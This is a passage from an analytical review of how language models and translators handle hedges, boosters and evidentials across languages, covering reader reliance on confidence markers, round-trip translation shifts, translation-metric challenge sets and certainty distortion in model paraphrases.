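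The English reliance rate is an average over all three bilingual groups, which makes the comparison between languages less exact. People relied on boosted answers in French 12 points less often than this average, but Rathi and colleagues report that the French speakers treated markers in the two languages roughly alike. The French speakers must therefore also have relied on boosted answers in English less than the other groups did.

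If their English rate was also 55 per cent, the German and Japanese speakers must have averaged about 72 per cent in English. If both groups were at 72, the Japanese speakers' increase from English to Japanese would be 7 points instead of 13, and their risk in Japanese would be 1.4 times their risk in English. The German speakers' decrease would be 10 points instead of 4. Publishing each group's English rate would show the actual differences.

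### Risk across all answers

Overreliance risk leaves out how often a model uses boosters, and therefore how often its readers meet a confident mistake. To include all answers, let *s* be the share of answers with a given type of marker, *e* the share of those that are wrong, and *r* the share on which readers rely. The overall risk is the sum over marker types *m*:

R = Σ s_m · e_m · r_m,

where the types are hedges, moderate phrases, boosters and plain statements. In GPT-4o's marker experiment the share of plain statements is zero, because the researchers dropped answers without a marker.

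The published figures are enough to calculate how much boosters contribute to this sum for English and German, but only an upper limit for Japanese. For French, the paper's text gives only the combined share of boosters and moderate phrases.

| Language | Share with a booster (%) | Wrong among these (%) | Reliance (%) | Boosted, wrong and relied on (% of all marked answers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
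| English | 42 | 11.3 | 66.3 | 3.1 |
| German | 53 | 15.4 | 61.9 | 5.1 |
| Japanese | at most 41 | 14.9 | 78.9 | at most 4.8 |

The German figure is slightly higher than the highest possible Japanese figure, although the overreliance risk is higher in Japanese. The Japanese figure would also be lower than the English one if boosters made up less than 27 per cent of GPT-4o's Japanese markers.

The hedged and moderate answers are harder to include. If the marked answers were about as accurate as GPT-4o's answers in general, 19.0 per cent of them were wrong in English. Boosted mistakes make up 4.7 points of this, which leaves 14.3 per cent of answers both wrong and unboosted. In Japanese, the remainder is at least 16.8 per cent. Let *q* be the share of these unboosted mistakes on which readers rely. In percentages of all marked answers, the overall risks are then

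R(English) = 3.1 + 14.3q and R(Japanese) = 4.8 + 16.8q,

if boosters had their maximum share of 41 per cent in Japanese. The value of *q* can differ between the languages. In English, nearly all the unboosted answers had moderate phrases, while in Japanese most had hedges.

If readers relied on half of the unboosted mistakes in English, the overall English risk would be 10.3 per cent. The Japanese risk would be the same if readers relied on 33 per cent of the unboosted mistakes in Japanese, or 40 per cent if boosters made up only 20 per cent of the Japanese markers. GPT-4o's extra hedging would protect Japanese readers overall only if they relied on a smaller share than this.

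Rathi and colleagues show that readers' behaviour in Japanese works against the effect of the extra hedging. They claim that it cancels the effect out, but their results don't show that the two are equal in size. Checking this would require the Japanese booster share, and the error and reliance rates for hedged and moderate answers in each language. The paper's text and tables don't give these numbers, and its charts show the reliance rates only as bars. The accuracy of the marked answers is also uncertain, especially in English, where most of GPT-4o's runs produced no marker.

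If a model hardly ever uses a marker, the sum is roughly its overall error rate times people's reliance on plain statements. People relied on plain statements slightly less in French and German than in English, and the extra reliance that Rathi and colleagues report for Japanese was on answers with a marker. In everyday use, differences in accuracy between languages may therefore matter more than how readers of each language interpret hedges.

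### Whether relying on a Japanese hedge is a mistake

Greater reliance on hedged answers is harmful only if those answers are unreliable. GPT-4o's Japanese hedges made up 59 per cent of its markers, so the hedged answers cannot have been much worse than its average. If the marked answers were as accurate as its Japanese answers in general, and the moderate ones were wrong at least as often as the boosted ones, then at most

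(22.9 − 0.41 × 14.9) / 0.59 ≈ 28.5 per cent

of the hedged answers were wrong. Readers who looked up every hedged answer would have found GPT-4o right at least seven times out of ten.

Whether that effort is worthwhile depends on what a mistake costs. If looking something up always gives the right answer, relying on the model is the better choice when

error rate × cost of a mistake < cost of looking it up.

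At an error rate of 28.5 per cent, a hedged answer is worth relying on unless a mistake would be more than about 3.5 times as bad as having to look up the answer. For a boosted Japanese answer, the threshold is about 6.7 times. A hedge should therefore make a reader somewhat more careful, but relying on a hedged answer to a trivia question can still be sensible. An answer about the dose of a medicine needs checking even if it is boosted.

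The wording of the hedges may also explain part of the difference between the languages. Four of GPT-4o's five most frequent Japanese hedges contain *to omou* ("I think"). Its most frequent English hedges, such as "It could be X" and "It might be X", present X only as a possibility. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers chose the five hedges for each language. If they took the most common ones, participants saw "I think it is" in Japanese and "it might be" in English, and would have had reason to rely more on the Japanese answers even without any difference in politeness.

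Researchers could separate the two explanations by showing Japanese readers *to omou* and *kamoshirenai* ("may") in separate conditions. If courtesy explains the extra reliance, the effect should be largest for *to omou*, especially in its polite form, *to omoimasu*. GPT-4o's most frequent markers were all in the plain form, so the experiment probably did not cover the polite style that many assistants use with customers.

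### Who took part and what they judged

Testing the same people in two languages helps control for individual differences in caution, because a cautious person is likely to be cautious in both. But bilinguals may carry habits from one language into the other, which would make the languages look more alike than they are for people who speak only one. The participants came from Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, and assessed their own language skills. Japanese people who speak advanced English and take part in online studies may interpret a model's answers differently from most people in Japan.

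The sample was small, so the estimates are imprecise. The Japanese reliance rate of 79 per cent is based on about 225 decisions, from 45 people who each saw five boosted answers. Its margin of error is between 5 and 12 percentage points, depending on how similar each person's five decisions were.

The trivia task hides the answer to isolate the effect of wording, but in ordinary use a reader sees the answer and can often tell that it looks wrong. Choosing to look up the answer "later" also had no downside for participants during the task. Readers might rely on more answers when they have a deadline and on fewer when they are asking about a medical test. The overreliance risk also combines reliance rates from geography questions with a model's error rates on a different kind of question, drawn from MMLU's school, university and professional subjects.

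Word order may have made the Japanese version differ from the others. An English response can be cut off after "It is most likely" and before the answer, but Endo and Hotta found that *to omou* almost always follows its clause. A Japanese response cut off before the answer would therefore usually lack this marker. The sample item in the researchers' paper is in English, so it does not show how they handled the Japanese version.

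Rathi and colleagues left Mandarin out of their experiment on reader reliance because the models produced too few Mandarin hedges to compare all three marker types. But GPT-4o used the most boosters in Mandarin, and about 14 per cent of its marked Mandarin answers were boosted mistakes. The booster part of the risk would have been lower than in German only if readers had relied on fewer than 35 per cent of these mistakes, and the lowest reliance rate in the experiment was 55 per cent, in French. Mandarin readers were therefore probably the most exposed to confident mistakes, at least among answers that carried a marker. The researchers could have tested only boosters and plain statements in Mandarin, or used the Mandarin hedges that crowdworkers had written for the prompts.

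No reader study published in 2026 seems to have measured how much people rely on hedged answers in languages other than English. The email study from September 2026 asked participants which of two AI drafts felt more natural, but the drafts were for emails they would send themselves. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues recruited only people in the United States for their earlier English study and warned that people from other cultures might respond differently. The evidence on readers in other languages still comes from 135 bilinguals and markers that 2024 models produced.

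## What happens to hedges in translation

People who read a text in translation see only the hedges that the translator kept or added. A certainty distortion is a change in how much certainty a text expresses after a translation or rewrite that should preserve its meaning. Human translators, translation programs and language models all cause these distortions, and language models do so even when they only reword an English sentence in English.

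### How a translation changes certainty

| Change | Original | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| The hedge disappears | German: *Der Zug ist wohl verspätet.* ("The train is late, I suppose.") | The train is late. |
| A stronger word replaces the hedge | English: unlikely | Chinese: *bù kěnéng* ("impossible") |
| A weaker word replaces the original | English: likely | French: *possible* ("possible") |
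| The translator follows local habits | English: I think there may be a slip in line 4. | German: *In Zeile 4 ist ein Fehler.* ("There is a mistake in line 4.") |
| The grammar has no counterpart | Turkish: *Hakan eve erken gelmiş.* | Hakan came home early. |

The German particle *wohl* is easy to lose because English has no similar particle and the sentence is complete without it. The Chinese example, *bù kěnéng*, comes from the IPCC's 2007 report, and the French example, *possible*, comes from the translators in the icon-array study. The hedges in the sentence about line 4 are probably only polite, so leaving them out could be harmless.

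The Turkish sentence is harder to translate. *Gelmiş* fits both a speaker who has only seen Hakan's briefcase and one who heard the news from his sister. "Hakan came home early" describes the event correctly, but English readers can't tell that the speaker never saw him. The translator has several ways to keep this information:

- "Hakan must have come home early" fits the briefcase but not the sister.
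- "I hear Hakan came home early" fits the sister but not the briefcase.
- "Apparently Hakan came home early" fits both, but it can also suggest doubt, which *gelmiş* need not express.

Without context, a translator can't choose between the first two. Adding "apparently" to every verb with -mIş would also be wrong. The word doesn't belong, for example, in *Bir varmış, bir yokmuş* ("once there was, once there wasn't"), the traditional opening of Turkish fairy tales. Translating -mIş with a simple past is often fine in casual talk, but in a witness statement it could make hearsay look like something the witness saw.

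Translating into Turkish creates the opposite problem, because the translator has to choose an ending that the English sentence doesn't determine. A speaker who sees a man's briefcase and guesses that he came might say *gelmiş*. If someone translates that into English as "came" and a program then translates "came" back as *geldi*, a Turkish reader may take the guess as first-hand knowledge, even though each step looks like an acceptable translation on its own.

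### Human translators between two sets of habits

Kranich's comparison of popular science in English and German also included German translations of the English articles. The translations contained fewer hedges such as "might" and "perhaps" than the English articles, but more than articles originally written in German. The translators had partly adapted the texts to German conventions and partly kept the English ones. Kranich relates the difference between the languages to a preference for indirectness and attention to the reader in English, and for directness and attention to content in German.

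The English articles and their German translations report the same research, so differences in evidence can't explain why the translations have fewer modal markers. The translators may still have expressed doubt in ways that a count of these markers misses, for example by describing the evidence as limited.

Whether this kind of adaptation is good translation depends on the hedge's purpose. One test is whether the author would remove the hedge if the evidence became conclusive. A researcher who writes "the drug may lower blood pressure" would drop "may" once several large trials had confirmed the effect. "May" expresses uncertainty here, so the translator should preserve its strength, even if that means avoiding the closest dictionary equivalent, such as *kěnéng* for "likely". A reviewer who writes "I would perhaps suggest a shorter title" would write the same however sure she was, so a German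 translator can make the sentence more direct without misleading anyone.

Hedges are hard to translate when they could express either modesty or uncertainty. Suppose a translator follows the German preference for words that express high probability and turns "this may explain the decline" into *das erklärt wahrscheinlich den Rückgang*, "this probably explains the decline". If the English author thought the explanation probable and wrote "may" out of modesty, the German sentence conveys her view well. If she knew only that nothing ruled it out, the translation makes the claim stronger than her evidence supports. A translator working from German into English can make the reverse mistake by adding "may" to a firm result because it sounds more natural. Counting hedges can't distinguish these cases, but researchers could ask readers of both versions how probable they think the claim is.

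### Round trips through 17 languages

Chechelnitsky, Lakshmy and colleagues, in *CONFI-Lingual*, measured how GPT-4o changes expressions of confidence when it translates. Their procedure had four steps:

1. They took English sentences containing markers such as "I'm pretty certain it's", based on the markers that Zhou, Hwang and colleagues had tested on readers.
2. GPT-4o translated each sentence into another language and then back into English. With 17 languages, this gave 3,570 round trips, or 210 per language.
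3. A statistical model gave the original sentence and the back-translation a confidence score each. It had learned from the earlier reader data how often people rely on an answer with a given marker.
4. The researchers compared the two scores.

By their criterion, confidence stayed about the same in 74.6 per cent of round-trip translations, rose in 15.2 per cent and fell in 10.2 per cent. In one case where it fell, translating "I'm pretty certain it's" into Kannada and back produced "it may be surprising that".

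The figure of 74.6 per cent is a poor measure of how often GPT-4o preserves certainty, because it partly depends on the threshold for counting a change. The researchers counted a change only if it was larger than 0.032, the standard deviation of all the changes. In any bell-shaped distribution, about 68 per cent of values lie within one standard deviation of the average, whether the changes are tiny or huge. The ratio of rises in certainty to falls, about 1.5 to 1, is more informative.

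The scoring model also limits what a single result can show. On markers it had not seen in training, its scores correlated strongly with people's actual reliance (0.91), but its average error was 0.314. If the error and the threshold for a change are on the same scale, the error is about ten times the threshold. Much of the error should cancel when the original sentence and its back-translation are similar, so the overall imbalance may still be real. The paper also makes a notation error by defining the change as the original score minus the back-translation score. That would make a rise negative, but the paper treats positive changes as rises.

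The rise in confidence was statistically significant in ten of the 17 languages.

| Relation to English | Significant rise | No significant rise |
|---|---|---|
| Related (Indo-European) | Belarusian, Greek, Latvian, Marathi, Portuguese, Russian, Scottish Gaelic | Nepali |
| Unrelated | Arabic, Finnish, Kannada | Indonesian, Japanese, Kazakh, Mandarin, Quechua, Telugu |

Chechelnitsky and colleagues found a significant rise in seven of the eight languages related to English, compared with three of the nine unrelated ones. This is evidence against their conclusion that rises are more likely in languages less similar to English. The amount of text available for a language seems to matter less, since both columns contain languages with plenty of text and languages with little.

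Round-trip translation can't show what readers of the other language would understand. If GPT-4o translates "likely" as *kěnéng* and then *kěnéng* as "likely", the score doesn't change, although Mandarin readers would have seen a weaker claim. When the score does rise, it doesn't show whether the first translation or the second caused the rise.

The design reveals even less about evidentials, because every text starts in English, so there is no original evidential to lose, and Turkish is not among the languages. A better test would be to take pairs of Turkish sentences that differ only in whether they use -DI or -mIş, translate them into English, and ask readers whether the speaker saw the event.

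### Fewer words for doubt

A translation can also keep the average level of certainty while losing the differences between claims. Comstock, Sharma and Belov (2025), in *Contextual effects of sentiment deployment in human and machine translation*, compared Google Translate with human translators on Russian texts. The texts were transcripts of the Russian president's press conferences at G8 and G20 summits from 2000 to 2015, and three classic novels by Dostoevsky, Lermontov and Pushkin. They drew up lists of positive, negative and epistemic words from existing dictionaries, then counted how many different words from each list appeared and how often each recurred.

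Human translators used a slightly wider range of epistemic words than the Russian authors, apparently choosing a synonym to suit each context. Google Translate used a narrower range and repeated the same words more often. The difference between human and machine translation in epistemic words was statistically significant for the novels combined, but varied in clarity from book to book. In Pushkin's novel, the total number of different words from all three lists was almost the same, with 1,105 for the machine and 1,092 for the human translator.

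Suppose an author uses three different words to mark three claims as 60, 75 and 90 per cent likely. A program translates all three words as "probably", which readers take to mean 75 per cent. The average certainty is unchanged, but readers can no longer tell which claim the author was most sure of. In the terms used for models' answers, the translation preserves calibration on average but loses discrimination. A study that measures only whether overall certainty rises or falls would miss this.

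Comstock and colleagues did not measure certainty, so their results don't show how often this happens. A smaller vocabulary might result from dropping synonyms such as "perhaps" and "maybe", which express the same degree of doubt. The researchers also tested Google Translate rather than a chat model, which might vary its wording more.

Standard measures of similarity did not reveal the narrowing. For Lermontov's novel, the researchers converted the Russian text and both translations into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then calculated the distances between them. The human translation was closer to the Russian than the other was, and the two translations were very similar to each other, but the distances did not single out the epistemic words.

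### Why quality scores can miss a changed hedge

Developers usually compare translation systems with automatic quality scores, because human assessment is slow and expensive. Chechelnitsky and colleagues checked whether one such score, CometKiwi, was related to the changes in confidence they had measured. CometKiwi is a model trained on human ratings that scores a translation by comparing it with the original. In the six languages tested (Arabic, Japanese, Kazakh, Latvian, Nepali and Scottish Gaelic), the correlation between quality and the change in confidence was between −0.06 and 0.08, and none of the values was significant. The correlation with the size of the change, regardless of direction, was between 0.02 and 0.12, so larger changes did not go with lower quality scores.

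This is weaker evidence against quality scores than it seems, because CometKiwi rated only the translation out of English, while the change in confidence also included the translation back. If GPT-4o translated a hedge correctly into Latvian and then strengthened it when translating back into English, CometKiwi's score would not reflect the mistake.

A more direct test gives a metric two translations, one of which has the wrong degree of certainty. Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou (2022), in *ACES*, built a collection of 36,476 such tests covering 68 kinds of error in 146 language pairs. One set deals with modal verbs translated from German into English. A typical item contains:

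- the original: *Mit der Einführung dieser Regelung könnte diese Freiheit enden.*
- a reference translation: "With this arrangement in place, this freedom might end."
- a good translation: "With the introduction of this regulation, this freedom could end."
- a bad translation: "With the introduction of this regulation, this freedom will end."

The researchers treated "may", "might" and "could" as equivalent and left out sentences in which "may" gives permission. They replaced the modal verb in some items and deleted it in others. A metric passes if it gives the good translation a higher score than the bad one.

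Metrics that count shared words can't pass this item because they give both translations the same score. Each translation shares five of its ten words with the reference: "with", "this" (twice), "freedom" and "end". Neither "could" nor "will" matches "might". A bad translation can even score higher than the correct one if its other words are closer to the reference. "With this arrangement in place, this freedom will end" would easily do so, because it shares eight of its nine words with the reference.

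Metrics based on language models can treat "could" and "might" as similar, but overlap with the reference's wording still affects many of their scores. Amrhein and colleagues tested this using translations with wrong names and numbers. The more the bad translation resembled the reference and the good one differed from it, the more often metrics that use a reference scored the bad one higher. This affected metrics that use only the original text much less.

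The results use a score that runs from −1 to 1. If *C* is the number of items a metric gets right and *D* the number it gets wrong, with ties counted as wrong, then

τ = (C − D) / (C + D).

The table shows the share of correct choices, (1 + τ) / 2, as a percentage for five of the 24 metrics. The main results include modal verbs in a group of 10,489 mistranslations, alongside errors such as the wrong gender for an occupation or words in the wrong order, and do not score them separately.

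| Metric | How it judges a translation | τ | Correct choices (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | counts word sequences shared with a reference | −0.251 | 37 |
| chrF | counts character sequences shared with a reference | 0.161 | 58 |
| BERTScore | compares its meaning with a reference | 0.362 | 68 |
| COMET-22 | uses the original and a reference; trained on human ratings | 0.542 | 77 |
| CometKiwi | uses the original; trained on human ratings | 0.637 | 82 |
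| Average of 24 metrics | – | 0.331 | 67 |

CometKiwi scored highest of the 24 metrics on this group, at 82 per cent, so Chechelnitsky and colleagues had chosen a relatively good metric. This result is compatible with the lack of correlation in their study, because a metric passes in ACES even if it scores "could" only slightly higher than "will". Across many different sentences, differences in grammar, vocabulary and length can easily outweigh that margin.

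The metrics of 2023 did not do clearly better than those of 2022. Moghe, Fazla and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Translation Meta Evaluation through Translation Accuracy Challenge Sets*, report an average τ across all mistranslations of 0.389 for 2022 and 0.382 for 2023, or about 69 per cent correct in both years. They warn that the years are not directly comparable, because about 7 per cent of the items gave different results even for metrics that had not changed. The best metric of 2023 on mistranslations, a version of Google's MetricX that uses no reference, was correct 86 per cent of the time. GEMBA-MQM, which asks a GPT model to mark the errors in a translation, was correct only 58 per cent of the time. Ties may explain part of its low score, since it would rate two translations equally if it found no error in either.

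These results don't show how well metrics from 2024 or later handle such errors. They also don't show whether any metric detects a missing -mIş, because the modal verb items all come from German. A developer who wants to know whether a system preserves hedges would need to test hedges separately in each language, with pairs like the one about *könnte*.

### Rewriting within English

Some of the changes in translation may have little to do with the other language. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked models to reword English sentences and found that rewording alone often changes how certain the sentences sound. In one example, a radiology report lists a chronic lung disease as a possible cause of a finding on a chest X-ray, but Qwen3-8B's paraphrase presents it as the actual cause.

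The researchers used 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. Five models paraphrased each sentence, rewrote the scientific findings as if for *The New York Times*, and simplified the radiology sentences for patients.

Belem and colleagues compared each rewrite directly with its source, because separate ratings of the two texts tended to miss small differences. They showed both texts to another model, GPT-5.4 mini, without indicating which was the original, and asked which one expressed the main finding with more certainty. It answered on a five-point scale from "clearly A" to "clearly B". They repeated the question with the texts in reverse order and recorded no difference if the two answers pointed in opposite directions. If δ is the result, positive when the rewrite is more certain and negative when it is less certain, the rate of certainty distortion is

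CD = (number of rewrites with δ ≠ 0) / (number of rewrites).

As a check on GPT-5.4 mini's judgments, 129 people compared the certainty of texts in a set of 240 pairs. They agreed only weakly with one another (0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). GPT-5.4 mini's answers correlated with the average of the human answers at 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a typical participant. The model is therefore a reasonable stand-in for an average reader, but many individual readers would disagree with it about a given pair.

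| Model | Science, paraphrase (%) | Science, news style (%) | Medical, paraphrase (%) | Medical, simplified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

The models changed the certainty of findings most often in the news task, at rates of around 75 per cent, but that task also required them to change the style. Claude and Gemini often used phrases such as "scientists have discovered", which drop the hedge. Journalists do this too, but their reports of the same findings differed in certainty from the originals only 23.9 per cent of the time. That comparison is rough, since the journalists had other aims and more context. Plain paraphrasing is closer to translation because it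 gives the models no reason to change the style, and the rates for that task were between 24 and 64 per cent.

Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. But on the scientific tasks, GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 raised and lowered it about equally often, and on the medical tasks Llama lowered it more often. Larger models also changed certainty, though not always in the same direction. The next table gives the share of rewrites with raised certainty, then the share with lowered certainty, calculated by subtracting the first figure from the total rate.

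| Model | Science, news style: raised / lowered (%) | Medical, paraphrase: raised / lowered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 23.2 / 21.1 | 20.8 / 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1 / 31.0 | 16.2 / 2.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6 / 25.2 | 19.9 / 9.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1 / 26.7 | 11.4 / 15.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7 / 24.0 | 17.4 / 10.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48.6 / 26.7 | 14.8 / 9.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9 / 19.6 | 15.5 / 3.1 |

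GPT-5.4 lowered the certainty of scientific news twice as often as it raised it, but raised the certainty of medical sentences nearly six times as often as it lowered it. The claim that models make texts sound more confident therefore needs checking for each model and kind of text.

Belem and colleagues also had each model paraphrase its own output up to five times and compared every version with the original. In the scientific sentences, nearly all the change came with the first paraphrase, but in the medical sentences certainty kept rising. After one paraphrase by Claude Haiku 4.5, 20 per cent of the medical sentences were more certain than the original, and after five, 40 per cent were. The share of less certain sentences hardly changed. The medical sentences contained about three times as many epistemic markers per 100 words, so they had more hedges left to lose in later rounds, though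 the researchers did not establish that this caused the continued rise.

Adding instructions to the prompt helped only partly. The researchers told the models to preserve the meaning, not to add unsupported content, and not to change the certainty of the original. With all three instructions, the average share of rewrites that were more or less certain than their source fell from 50.6 to 40.1 per cent for scientific paraphrases and from 64.3 to 41.9 per cent for news. The instruction about certainty roughly balanced increases and decreases in certainty, so an average change near zero would hide many errors in individual sentences.

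### From rewriting to translation

The English results show that a model can change a hedge even when the target language has exactly the same hedge. A machine translation may therefore drop a "perhaps" for reasons other than the grammar or habits of the target language. The results are also a reason to be careful with texts that pass through several steps, such as a foreign medical report that one model translates, another summarises and a third simplifies for the patient.

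The rates for paraphrasing do not carry over to translation. A paraphrase has to use different words, which makes a model less likely to keep the original hedge, while a translator can often use the nearest equivalent, so translation could cause fewer changes. It could also cause more, because equivalents such as "likely" and *kěnéng* may differ in strength and some forms have no equivalent. The imbalance was similar in *CONFI-Lingual*, where rises in certainty were 1.5 times as common as falls. This is consistent with a shared cause, but the two studies measured certainty differently.

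Researchers could separate the effect of rewriting from the effect of changing language by having one model paraphrase a set of English sentences and also translate them into German. English speakers would judge how probable the claims in the originals and paraphrases sound, and German speakers would judge the translations. If certainty rose by the same amount in the paraphrases and the translations, rewriting would be the likely cause. A larger rise in the translations would point to the change of language. Human translations of the same sentences would show how much of that extra rise is ordinary adaptation to German.

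Belem and colleagues' measure would need new validation before it could be used to compare a text with its translation. Their judge compares two English texts, and they leave other languages to future work. A judge comparing an English sentence with a Japanese one would have to determine whether *to omou* expresses doubt or courtesy in that context, and Japanese readers themselves may disagree about this.

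A prompt to preserve certainty might also reduce distortion in translation, but it might not preserve evidentials. A translator could keep a Turkish speaker's certainty and still omit that she heard the news from someone else. The prompt would need a separate instruction to preserve the source of the information, and to add a phrase such as "I hear" only where the context makes that source clear.
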